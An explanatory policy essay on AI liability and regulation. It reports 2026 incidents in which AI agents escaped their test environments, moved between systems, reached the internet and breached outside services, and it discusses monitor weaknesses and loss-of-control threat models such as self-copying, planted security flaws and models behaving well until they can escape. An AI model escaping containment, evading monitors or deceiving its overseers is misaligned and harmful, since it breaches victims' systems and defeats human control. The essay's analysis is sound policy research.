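| OpenAI announces a training pause | 18 August | 38 | Voluntary |
| Anthropic discloses its own pauses | 31 August | 51 | Voluntary |
| OpenAI pauses training again | 20 September | 71 | Voluntary |
| White House accord | 29 September | 80 | Voluntary |
| Senate hearing | 30 September | 81 | None |
| Australia's plan for an AI safety law | 10 November | 122 | Announced, not yet binding |
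| A new federal AI safety law in the US or Australia | None by early December | – | Would be binding |

OpenAI acted first. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Axios put the pause at two weeks. The pause applied to the trial-and-error training that prepares the latest models for release, and OpenAI later wrote that it had held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August.

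Anthropic also had to deal with break-ins. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted external hacking tests and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused frontier model training in September after an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. The pause lasted 11 days and also covered the company's internal use of its frontier models, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses. OpenAI fixed the problems it found and resumed training on 1 October, then announced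 the resumption on 23 October.

These discoveries count in favour of the September pause and against the August one, because if agents could still get out in late September, the earlier pause had left serious holes. OpenAI says its agents found no easy route to the internet that would also have hidden them from its monitors. But in a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found a weakness that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified the fixes.

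The White House accord, which President Trump signed with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, calls for more outside checking, but only on a voluntary basis. It leaves room for later regulation but relies mainly on measures such as internal and external safety auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump called the commitments "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied at the next day's hearing that companies could choose to stop being morally bound, according to Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026).

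At that hearing, Senator Hawley argued for developer liability, a position at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Chris Painter, the president of METR, told senators that agents now do too much, too fast, for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI to monitor AI. He asked for more public information about incidents and how well safeguards work. Several senators agreed with him. MeriTalk reports that others worried more about falling behind China. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. Two weeks earlier, Hawley and Blumenthal had been pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

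### Australia's planned law

Australia has gone further towards binding rules, in response to an incident whose direct effects its prime minister described as minor. On 10 November, 47 days after Anthony Albanese announced the Medicare breach, his government said it would create an AI safety regulator. The regulator could penalise companies that break mandatory safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks.

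The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the Medicare breach. One is to create a crime of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if its model did harm and it had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. This crime would apply only after harm occurred, under a standard similar to negligence. The breach prompted the government to legislate, but most of its plan would apply before harm occurs, through independent checks and security duties.

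None of these measures is in force. Albanese said the recommendations included mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations only ask officials to consider such reporting and set no start date. The government plans to introduce its AI bill in 2027, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. For now, OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves whether to tell the victims of breaches by their agents, though both have told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report them.

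### Fast action, few obligations

There is a good case that the warnings worked. Nobody is known to have died or been injured in the Hugging Face or Medicare incidents, yet within about ten weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, two leading developers interrupted valuable work, one of them twice. By contrast, the FAA responded to the Lion Air crash, which killed 189 people, by changing a manual.

The counterargument is that the companies chose what to pause and when to resume. Boeing couldn't end the FAA's 20-month grounding of the MAX by announcing that it had fixed the software, but OpenAI could end its own pause with such an announcement. A rival that ignored the warnings could have kept training through August and September without breaking any rule, and competition gives companies a reason to keep any pause short.

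The speed of the response also depended on someone identifying who was responsible. OpenAI's agents had flooded RubyGems two months before they reached Hugging Face, but no AI company was publicly linked to the attack, so no pause or hearing followed. OpenAI also went ahead with its hacking tests in July despite the warnings its staff had seen in May and June. The earliest warnings were missed or set aside, much like the near miss on the Lion Air aircraft.

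It would be unfair to expect a new law within five months. Congress tightened the rules for certifying aircraft in December 2020, almost 26 months after the Lion Air crash. It gave the FDA power to order label changes and new studies in September 2007, three years after Merck withdrew Vioxx. In the meantime, the FAA protected passengers by using its existing power to ground aircraft. American officials have no similar power to take a frontier model out of use, so for now they depend on the companies' goodwill.

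The November 2026 midterm elections improved the prospects for legislation. Democrats won both houses of Congress. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus that plans to investigate AI failures quickly and help write bills. Lau and colleagues write that Representative Trahan was reworking a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting, though her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Other proposals would require independent evaluation of frontier models or a way to shut them down.

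But on 4 December AP found no clear consensus on which of these ideas could pass, or on whether a federal law should override state ones. Trump still opposes anything he thinks would hold the industry back. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects divided government to leave both the scope and the timing of any law uncertain. If Congress took as long as it did after the Lion Air crash, a federal law would arrive in about September 2028. OpenAI's agents got past their restrictions again only ten weeks after the Hugging Face break-in began.

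## When would a response after harm come too late?

A federal AI law passed in 2028 would come too late to stop the break-ins of 2026. With a more serious kind of harm, the same delay could be disastrous. Critics who say that outcome-based rules act too late are comparing two lengths of time. A response is in time only if

time to detect + time to attribute + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm becomes irreversible

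The left side is the response lag. The formula illustrates the argument and is not a published result. In real events, the stages can overlap, and a victim can sometimes skip one. Hugging Face threw out OpenAI's agents before it knew whose they were, and RubyGems closed registrations without knowing who was flooding the site. But such measures protect only the victim. To stop the same agents from attacking somebody else, someone has to work out which developer is running them.

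Every death is irreversible, so a rule that applies only after someone dies comes too late for that person. For harms that build up over time, a more useful limit than irreversibility is the point at which the losses exceed what society will accept, or at which nobody can stop them from growing.

### An 84-day lag

OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare breach and another 30 to report it to Services Australia. Suppose a more serious harm costs a steady $1 million a day, and the victim stops it on the day the developer's email arrives, after the same 84 days. The total cost is $84 million. The delay has prolonged the harm but has not made it harder to stop.

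Now suppose the daily cost starts at $1 million and doubles every seven days, as it might if a program were copying itself from one computer to the next. In 84 days it doubles 12 times, so it grows by a factor of

2^(84/7) = 2^12 = 4,096

By the end, the harm costs $4.1 billion a day. The total is about $41 billion, half of it from the last week.

The table shows how much a faster response would help.

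| Days to discover | Days to tell the victim | Total lag | Total cost if the harm is constant | Total cost if it doubles weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 30 | 84 | $84 million | $41 billion |
| 54 | 3 | 57 | $57 million | $2.8 billion |
| 3 | 30 | 33 | $33 million | $255 million |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | $6 million | $8 million |

Saving a day at any stage reduces the cost by the same amount, so shortening the longest stage, which here is discovery, helps most. A 72-hour reporting deadline would prevent more than 90% of the cost of the growing harm, but $2.8 billion would remain. That is about 11 times as much as would remain if OpenAI had instead discovered the harm in three days and kept its slow reporting.

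However, people tend to notice a harm that keeps growing. The Medicare breach stayed hidden partly because it was small and stayed small. If somebody notices the growing harm on day 28, when it costs $16 million a day, and officials then need 30 days to decide and act, the daily cost grows roughly another 20-fold, to more than $300 million. When a harm is obvious and spreads fast, delays in deciding and acting can therefore matter more than delays in discovering it. The FAA took 135 days to ground the 737 MAX even though it knew what had gone wrong.

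The example assumes that somebody can stop the harm in the end. If nobody can, a faster warning achieves much less.

### Five kinds of catastrophe

| Harm | Would smaller harms come first? | Would withdrawing the model stop it? | Could anyone still sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen | Possibly not | No, once it is spreading | After a limited outbreak, yes |
| Attack on infrastructure | Probably | Only while the model is carrying out the attack | Yes, if victims can trace it |
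| Dangerous weights released openly | Probably, but after the release | Nobody can withdraw every copy | Yes, if victims can trace the model |
| Loss of control of an AI system | Disputed | Nobody could withdraw it | Perhaps not |
| Slow social damage | Yes, but they are hard to recognise | Hardly, if people switch to another model | Rarely |

Outcome-based rules work best against attacks on infrastructure, because early attacks give warning and engineers can repair much of the damage. They work least well against a pathogen or a loss of control over AI, where the first serious harm may be irreversible.

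Suppose a model helps somebody make a contagious pathogen. The model's part is over before the first patient falls ill, and by then that patient may already have infected others. Withdrawing the model might prevent a second attack, but it wouldn't cure anyone. The useful response is public health measures such as contact tracing, quarantine and stockpiled vaccines, which doctors can start without knowing that AI was involved.

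An outcome-based trigger could miss warnings that hurt nobody, such as a failed attempt, a suspicious order for DNA or a conversation flagged by a developer's classifier. Some developers have acted without waiting for an outbreak. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

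**Attack on infrastructure.** Criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI in cyberattacks, so smaller attacks would probably come before one that shut down a power grid. A developer can switch off an attacking agent that runs on the developer's computers, but switching off a model doesn't remove malicious software that attackers have already used it to write.

Curl and Rozenshtein argue that rules applied beforehand may be essential for harms that leave little time to respond, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. In such an attack, even the two and a half hours OpenAI needed to stop its training run in September could be too long.

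The time available to respond can change. Suppose a hospital's generators have fuel for three days. If engineers take four days to restore power, patients may die. If the generators had fuel for five days, the same four-day response would be fast enough.

When a developer openly releases the weights of a dangerous model, the irreversible step comes before any harm. Hosting sites can take the model down, which deters many casual users. But as Bengio and colleagues point out, determined users may already have copies, and the developer can't make them install a fix. Small cases of misuse would probably come before serious harm and would help with decisions about the next model, but by then this model's weights would already be public.

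Harm from a closed model, whose weights stay secret, could give a more useful warning. On a capability index in the same safety report, the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones in 2025. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put the gap at only months in 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. If a closed model causes a new kind of harm, officials have roughly that long before an open model can do the same. An 84-day lag would use up nearly all of a three-month gap.

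**Loss of control**, in the safety report, means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the safety report, had earlier suggested with Hinton and colleagues how this might happen, in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024). They suggest that a system could copy itself across servers around the world, as computer worms do. It could also plant security flaws in the code it writes for people and exploit them later.

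Using evidence published before December 2025, the safety report concluded that existing systems weren't capable of this. OpenAI's agents have since escaped their restricted environments several times. As far as anyone knows, staff regained control each time.

Experts disagree about whether smaller harms would come before larger ones. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that they would, because organisations don't trust a system with important decisions until it has handled less important ones reliably. They imagine a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it controlled anything important.

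Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives a similar example of an early warning, in which an AI system manipulates people into joining a risky drug trial. But he adds that a system with a better understanding of its situation might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. Models have become better at recognising when they are being tested, which is some evidence for his concern. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and expect better AI to help detect it as well as carry it out.

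The incidents of 2026 partly support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because small escapes did come before any large one. But OpenAI continued its hacking tests in June and July despite the warnings its staff had seen, which counts against the part of the argument about shutdown and redesign. The agents had also gained access that nobody had given them, so an organisation can't rely only on being careful about what it lets a system do.

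AI could gradually weaken people's critical thinking, their trust in the news or their contact with other people. There may be years in which to act, but the damage consists of many small harms that are difficult to recognise as warnings. For example, about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania, which Bengio and colleagues put at roughly 490,000 people. They found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem, and people who are already unwell may use chatbots more.

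A response can come too late even when the harm is slow. If researchers need ten years to show that relying on AI at school stops children from learning to write well, many of those children will have left school by then. A lawsuit is unlikely to come any sooner, because each pupil would struggle to prove what she would otherwise have learned.

### A late response and a failed deterrent

Liability may prevent harm even though courts award damages only after harm occurs. Suppose a factory boiler explodes and a court awards damages three years later. The award comes too late to stop that explosion, but fear of having to pay one may have led other factory owners to maintain their boilers for years. If the threat works well enough, no boiler explodes and no court has to apply the law.

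A response can be quick even when deterrence has failed. Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's agents within days, but the prospect of being sued had not made OpenAI secure its tests beforehand.

Liability deters a developer only if the developer expects, when it makes its decision, that someone will trace the harm to it, that a court will hold it liable and that it will have something to lose. Delay weakens deterrence only indirectly. At an interest rate of 5%, a $1 billion award ten years from now costs a company about as much as $610 million today, and the executives who took the risk may have left by then. The prospect of such an award is still a strong reason for caution.

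A catastrophe can remove the threat of liability. Nobody could sue over human extinction, and a lesser disaster might leave no working courts. Weil argues that even if the courts survived, an accident that killed a million people would bankrupt the developer. Faster courts would not help, because the developer would have nothing more to lose or nobody would be left to collect damages.

Weil made this argument partly in reply to Anthropic, which in 2024 objected to parts of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed. The company wanted the state to rely on deterrence, by "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes", instead of enforcing rules before any harm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed a public statement that treated extinction as a serious risk. Weil pointed out that a penalty that applies only after a catastrophe can't deter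 one that causes extinction.

The difference between responding too late and failing to deter matters most when a developer releases a model's weights openly. No response can retrieve the weights after publication, but deterrence has a good chance of working beforehand, because the developer makes one deliberate decision, usually under its own name, and may have a lot of money to lose. Deterrence is weaker if the developer expects nobody to trace the harm to its model, or if the possible harm is larger than its assets.

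Slow social damage may leave plenty of time to respond, but liability does very little to deter it because few people have a legal claim. Governments are also hard to deter. Weil (2024) notes in *The limits of liability* that the law shields many of them from lawsuits and that officials respond more to political incentives than financial ones. If a government agency's AI system attacked a power grid, engineers might restore power in time, even though the threat of damages had done nothing to prevent the attack.

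### Precaution or resilience

Where a response would come too late and the threat of damages is too weak a deterrent, governments can restrict dangerous AI beforehand as a precaution, or make society more resilient to the harm. Resilience is meant to limit the harm and give people more time to respond, as extra generator fuel does for a hospital during a power cut.

In their 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues describe governments' choice of when to act as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work or even do harm, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The report recommends no particular policy. The dilemma is harder when the only conclusive evidence of a danger would be a pandemic, because governments then have to decide without that evidence.

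In a 2024 paper, Bengio and 24 coauthors argue for early action because being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too soon. They write that climate change took decades to be acknowledged and confronted, and that AI may not allow that long. They want governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, or to halt it until adequate protections exist. Developers would have to show that their plans keep the risk acceptable, so regulators wouldn't have to prove a danger first. Liability would remain one of several tools.

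This approach suits pathogens, open release and loss of control because it lets a government act before the irreversible step. However, tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't reliably show that a model lacks one. The 2024 paper therefore proposes large safety margins, which means restricting some models that would have done no harm. The approach would also do little about slow social damage, which can come from ordinary use of models that pass every safety test.

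The claim that unpreparedness costs more depends on how likely a catastrophe is. A restriction that costs $20 billion and would prevent a $1 trillion catastrophe is worthwhile if the chance of the catastrophe is above 2%. Two people who put that chance at 10% and 0.1% would therefore disagree about whether to adopt the restriction. Estimates of AI risk often differ by a factor of ten or more, and Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can settle such disagreements, because there are no comparable past events to count and no precise model to calculate from.

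Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers never intended, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research might reveal whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question. They also argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject.

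But the asteroid also shows why governments sometimes have to act before they know. Suppose a mission to deflect it would have taken five years. Governments would have had nearly three years to gather evidence before they had to launch the mission or give up the chance, whatever the astronomers had learned by then. As in the option-value models, the value of waiting for research depends on whether the answer arrives before the last useful moment to act. Nobody knows when that moment would be for a loss of control.

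Precaution also does harm, which can last. Weil writes that American rules almost entirely stifled the development of nuclear energy, although it has proved about as safe as wind and solar power. Kapoor and Narayanan cite encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software and sought guaranteed access to private messages because it feared that criminals would communicate in secret. Court rulings and executive action rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

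These examples show that a government can restrict a useful technology for too long. They are less helpful for judging an irreversible danger, because the government was able to drop its encryption rules when they proved mistaken, whereas an open release is permanent.

Kapoor and Narayanan mainly object that strict controls on AI would have to keep growing. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the methods for building AI models are widely known. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would have to restrict open models and perhaps paid access to closed ones. If the controls failed, a society that had relied on them would be badly unprepared.

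They would rather invest in resilience. To protect against cyberattacks, they propose paying experts, assisted by AI, to find flaws in the computer systems of schools, hospitals and power grids. Software that finds flaws faster than any human has been freely available for years, and defenders made it one of their main tools. To protect against a pathogen, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track access to dangerous materials, since an attacker needs supplies, equipment and practical skill as well as information.

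Resilience is a strong defense against attacks on infrastructure. It works whether the attacker used an open model, a closed one or no AI at all, so nobody has to trace the attack first. It is also a partial defense against pathogens, though one that spread faster than doctors could respond could still overwhelm a society. For slow social damage, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend protecting institutions such as the free press. This seems sensible, but it is hard to measure how well such protection works.

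Regulating AI by observed harm is least convincing for a loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously support open releases because they spread power, but accept that such releases could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected. But changing course takes time, and no government could take back models that developers had already released.

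Both sides support incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run, because it could give defenders time to prepare.

Withholding a closed model from the public gives defenders time only until an equally capable open model appears. Suppose hospitals need six months to repair the flaws that a new closed model can find, and an open model matches it after four. Withholding the closed model protects the hospitals for four months and leaves them exposed for two. Those four months help only if somebody uses them to make the repairs, and Kapoor and Narayanan describe the US government's record on resilience so far as underwhelming.

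## Can liability be made to deter a catastrophe that no one could pay for?

Character.AI, the chatbot company that Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Under Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law, a company can keep operating while a court supervises the repayment of its debts or, as in this case, the sale of its business. The claims against Character.AI were tiny compared with the trillion-dollar harms in earlier examples, but they show what can happen to victims when a defendant runs short of money.

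Families alleged that Character.AI's chatbots had given harmful advice, contributed to two children's suicides and exposed children to sexualised and bullying conversations, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. The company had reached preliminary settlements with five of the families. Forty state attorneys general were negotiating as a group over claims that chatbots had posed as licensed medical professionals, and authorities in the UK, Italy, Russia and Australia were investigating.

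Mint reports that the company estimated its assets and liabilities at $50 million to $100 million. The estimate was partly a guess, because no court had decided what the lawsuits were worth.

Legal costs added to Character.AI's losses, but the company would have lost money even if nobody had sued. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing the chief executive's court declaration, reports that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, nearly twice its highest monthly revenue ever. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

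The case is therefore poor evidence that lawsuits can bankrupt a healthy AI company. Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* notes that Character.AI barred teenagers from talking to its chatbots in 2025. This is some evidence that legal pressure changed the company's conduct, but the ban came after the first deaths and lawsuits.

### What was left for the victims

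On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by the venture fund Octave, had won an auction for the app and the business. Smirks and Pangs opened with a bid of $10 million, according to Exame's *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (2026), and won with $24.7 million in cash. Non-cash items brought the bid's value to $32 million, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Disney offered another $20 million for a permanent licence to some of the technology and for some of the company's own legal claims.

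Neither sale was final at that point. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said it expected to complete both sales around the end of December, after a court hearing on the 7th and 8th.

The two bids add up to $44.7 million in cash, less than the lowest figure in the company's estimate of its liabilities. Bankruptcy costs and any secured lenders come before injured people, who usually share what remains with suppliers and other ordinary creditors. The families who also settled with Google are in a better position, because Google can pay its part whatever happens to Character.AI. Liability insurance can also help victims of a bankrupt company, if the company bought enough.

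The company had already lost much of what made it valuable. Google licensed its technology and rehired its founders in 2024. By the time of the sale, 66 of its 86 employees had moved to Disney, which expected to pay them $180 million over three years, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. This pay is nine times what Disney offered the company for the licence. Creditors can claim a share of the licence fee but not of the salaries.

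Disney insisted that the Character.AI deal go through bankruptcy, partly because of the legal risks, according to Business Standard's *Disney offers jobs to Character.AI staff after chatbot startup's bankruptcy*. The states' lawyers objected that the hiring had made the company less attractive to other bidders. The judge let the sale process continue but did not approve the liability releases that Disney and the former employees had negotiated. The court could still consider them later.

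In Shavell's model of a judgment-proof firm, assets are fixed, but an AI company's assets can shrink between the harm and the judgment because its most valuable employees are free to leave. Liability may therefore deter such a company less than its valuation suggests. Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets*.

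### Paying for a catastrophe that did not happen

Weil has tried to design liability that would work even for harms no company could pay for, which he calls "practically non-compensable". These include human extinction, a disaster that leaves no working courts, and any harm too large to insure.

In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said that existing insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so a policy of that size would cover roughly 1,000 deaths. Weil's paper set the limit of what is insurable at $1 trillion. He suggested that courts start with a low limit and raise it for any developer that manages to buy more cover.

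Below that limit, Weil relies on strict liability and compulsory insurance. Courts or legislatures would treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. If different companies trained, adapted and sold a model, a judge would decide which of those steps was abnormally dangerous, and any company responsible for the other steps would be liable only for negligence. Before release, a regulator would estimate the worst harm the model could do and require enough insurance to cover it. Weil prefers this to an ordinary licence because he trusts an insurer's price more than an official's decision to approve or refuse a model.

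For harms above the limit, he would use punitive damages. When an AI system injures somebody in a way that could easily have been much worse, the developer would pay for the injury and also for the catastrophe it had risked. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the formula for one plaintiff's share, S:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

- N is the expected non-compensable harm from the developer's conduct, meaning its probability multiplied by its size.
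- C_P is the plaintiff's actual loss.
- C_T is the total compensable harm the developer's conduct was expected to cause.
- E_P is the elasticity of the catastrophic risk with respect to the plaintiff's kind of injury. It measures how far precautions against the injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.
- E_A is the average of that elasticity over all the compensable harms.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, so N is $1 billion. It also has a 1 in 100 chance of a related near miss that costs one victim $50 million. That makes C_T 1% of $50 million, or $0.5 million. This is the only compensable harm in the example, so E_P equals E_A and the last fraction is 1. The award is

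S = $1 billion × ($50 million / $0.5 million) = $100 billion

The developer would pay 2,000 times what the victim lost. The figure is so high because 99 times out of 100, a developer that takes this risk has no near miss and pays nothing. Before release, it faces a 1% chance of paying $100 billion, an expected cost of $1 billion, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe.

Another passage in the same piece could lead a court to a much smaller award. Weil writes that estimating C_T means working out how much compensable harm the system has actually done. On that reading, C_T is $50 million and the award is $1 billion. The developer's expected cost would be only $10 million, a hundredth of the risk it created. Weil wants developers to expect to pay for roughly as much harm as they expect to cause, so a statute would have to define C_T as the harm expected in advance.

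### The weight on related harms

The elasticities matter when a model can hurt people in several ways. The elasticity is 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%.

Suppose an agent that manages a company's payments has a 1 in 100 chance of losing $50 million by deceiving its supervisors, and the same chance of losing that much through a currency error. C_T is now $1 million. Precautions against deception would do a lot to prevent a catastrophe, with an elasticity of 0.8, while precautions against currency errors would do little, with an elasticity of 0.2. The average elasticity is 0.5.

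| Cause of the loss | Actual loss | E_P / E_A | Punitive damages | Expected cost before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | $50 million | 1.6 | $80 billion | $800 million |
| Currency error | $50 million | 0.4 | $20 billion | $200 million |

The expected cost still adds up to $1 billion, but most of it now comes from the failure that is better evidence of the danger. Someone would have to measure those elasticities, and no court has ever had to do anything similar.

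The formula also requires a plaintiff with a loss. Hugging Face could probably prove one, since its staff had to stop and investigate the intrusion, and agents breaking out of a test is plausibly related to a loss of control. A near miss that caused no loss would have no plaintiff, however dangerous it was.

An award of $100 billion would bankrupt most developers, so the judgment-proof problem returns in a milder form. Under ordinary liability, a developer with $50 billion in assets has an expected loss of about $5.5 million in the first example, almost all of it from the catastrophe. With Weil's punitive damages, the developer would lose everything in either a near miss or a catastrophe, and its expected loss rises to about $505 million. That is roughly 90 times as much, but only half of the expected harm.

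Each award can be smaller when near misses are more common. If the chance of a near miss were 1 in 10, the developer would owe $10 billion in punitive damages for each one, which it could pay. The developer with $50 billion could pay in full only if the chance were at least about 2%.

### The Supreme Court's limits on punitive damages

The US Supreme Court has held that very large punitive awards can violate the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Its best-known guidance comes from *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003). Curtis Campbell had caused a car crash that killed one man and disabled another. His insurer, State Farm, refused to settle for his policy's $50,000 limit, and a jury found him liable for more than three times that amount. He and his wife then sued State Farm for bad faith. The Utah courts eventually awarded them $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages.

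The Supreme Court found this ratio of 145 to 1 excessive. It set no fixed maximum, but said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process. It added that when compensation is already substantial, punitive damages equal to the compensation might be the most a court can award. The Utah Supreme Court later reduced the punitive award to about $9 million.

At a 9-to-1 ratio of punitive damages to compensation, the victim of the $50 million near miss could receive at most $450 million in punitive damages. Before release, the developer's expected cost from those damages would be $4.5 million, less than half a percent of the $1 billion in expected harm. In Weil's formula, this ratio is N divided by C_T when the elasticities are equal. It would therefore stay in single digits only if the expected harm from catastrophes was less than ten times the expected harm from ordinary accidents,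 but in the example it is 2,000 times as large.

A plaintiff in an AI case could argue that punitive damages for a near miss should reflect the harm it could have caused. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages when the actual loss was only $19,000, a ratio of more than 500 to 1. Several justices took into account the harm the defendant's scheme could have done if it had succeeded. But the potential victim in *TXO* was mainly the plaintiff. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court said that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people who are not part of the lawsuit. Most of the people who would die in an AI catastrophe would not be part of the lawsuit.

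American courts also usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, which would exclude most strict liability cases. Weil therefore thinks legislation is a more likely route than judges changing their minds. A legislature could remove the malice requirement, and it could publish the damages formula to give developers the fair notice that the Supreme Court requires. However, the constitutional limit on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would still apply.

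A legislature might do better with a civil penalty, paid to the state after a near miss. Courts would then apply the constitutional ban on excessive fines, which prohibits fines that are grossly disproportionate to the offence. Unlike the limit on punitive damages, that test has no guideline favouring a single-digit ratio to compensatory damages, although a court might still reject a $100 billion penalty. A penalty would also avoid giving one plaintiff an enormous windfall, and the developer's incentive would be the same because it depends on how much the developer pays, not on who receives the money. Some states already reduce such windfalls by taking part of any punitive award, and Indiana takes 75%.

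### Catastrophes without near misses

Weil accepts that his scheme would work poorly if developers expected near misses to be rare, as they might for an engineered pathogen or a loss of control. They would then have little reason to fear punitive damages.

Deterrence depends on the developer's forecast. If a near miss has a 1 in 100 chance but the developer believes it is 1 in 10,000, the developer will put the expected cost of a $100 billion award at $10 million instead of $1 billion. Weil proposes compulsory insurance to address such misjudgements. This helps with harms an insurer can cover, but less with punitive damages, which California and New York generally don't allow insurers to pay. Insurers there would have no reason to include these damages in the premium unless the law changed.

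Another objection is that developers might prevent the small, visible harms without reducing the catastrophic risk. A company could, for example, train an agent to avoid only the deceptions that customers would notice. Weil designed the formula to account for this. If the developer in the first example halves the chance of a near miss but leaves the catastrophic risk alone, C_T also halves and the award doubles to $200 billion. The expected cost is still $1 billion, so the developer saves almost nothing. If it halves the catastrophic risk instead, it saves $500 million.

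However, this protection works only if the developer can pay. A company with $50 billion loses the same $50 billion whether the award is $100 billion or $200 billion. If it halves the chance of a near miss without making a catastrophe any less likely, its expected loss falls from about $500 million to about $250 million. Weil recognises a milder version of this problem, which is why he gives the elasticity so much weight, but that can't help once an award exceeds the company's assets. A developer that eliminated near misses would never pay punitive damages.

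### Can a jury estimate the chance of a catastrophe?

Under Weil's proposal, a jury would estimate the risk that a reasonable developer would have seen in the particular model when training or releasing it, given what the actual developer knew or should have known. The jury would not have to decide how likely AI in general is to destroy humanity.

Evaluators could help by studying one route to catastrophe at a time. One set of tests would estimate the chance that the model could follow the route, and another the chance that it would do so if it could. If those chances were 5% and 0.2%, the combined chance would be 1 in 10,000, and the expected harm from a $10 trillion catastrophe would be the $1 billion in the example. The evaluators would then add up the expected harm from every route they studied. Weil regards the total as a minimum, since there may be routes nobody thought of.

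The accident can help evaluators choose which routes to study, but Weil warns against using it to raise the estimate in hindsight, because the developer didn't know about the accident when it released the model.

He expects each side to bring its own experts, as in other trials, and juries to be imprecise. He thinks this matters little as long as juries don't err consistently in one direction, because a developer responds to what it expects to pay on average. But awards that are right on average can still deter too little if the developer can't pay the largest ones. Suppose the accurate award is $100 billion, but half of juries would award $10 billion and the other half $190 billion. A developer with $100 billion in assets could pay the accurate award in full. With these juries, it would pay $10 billion half the time and lose its whole $100 billion the other half, an average of $55 billion.

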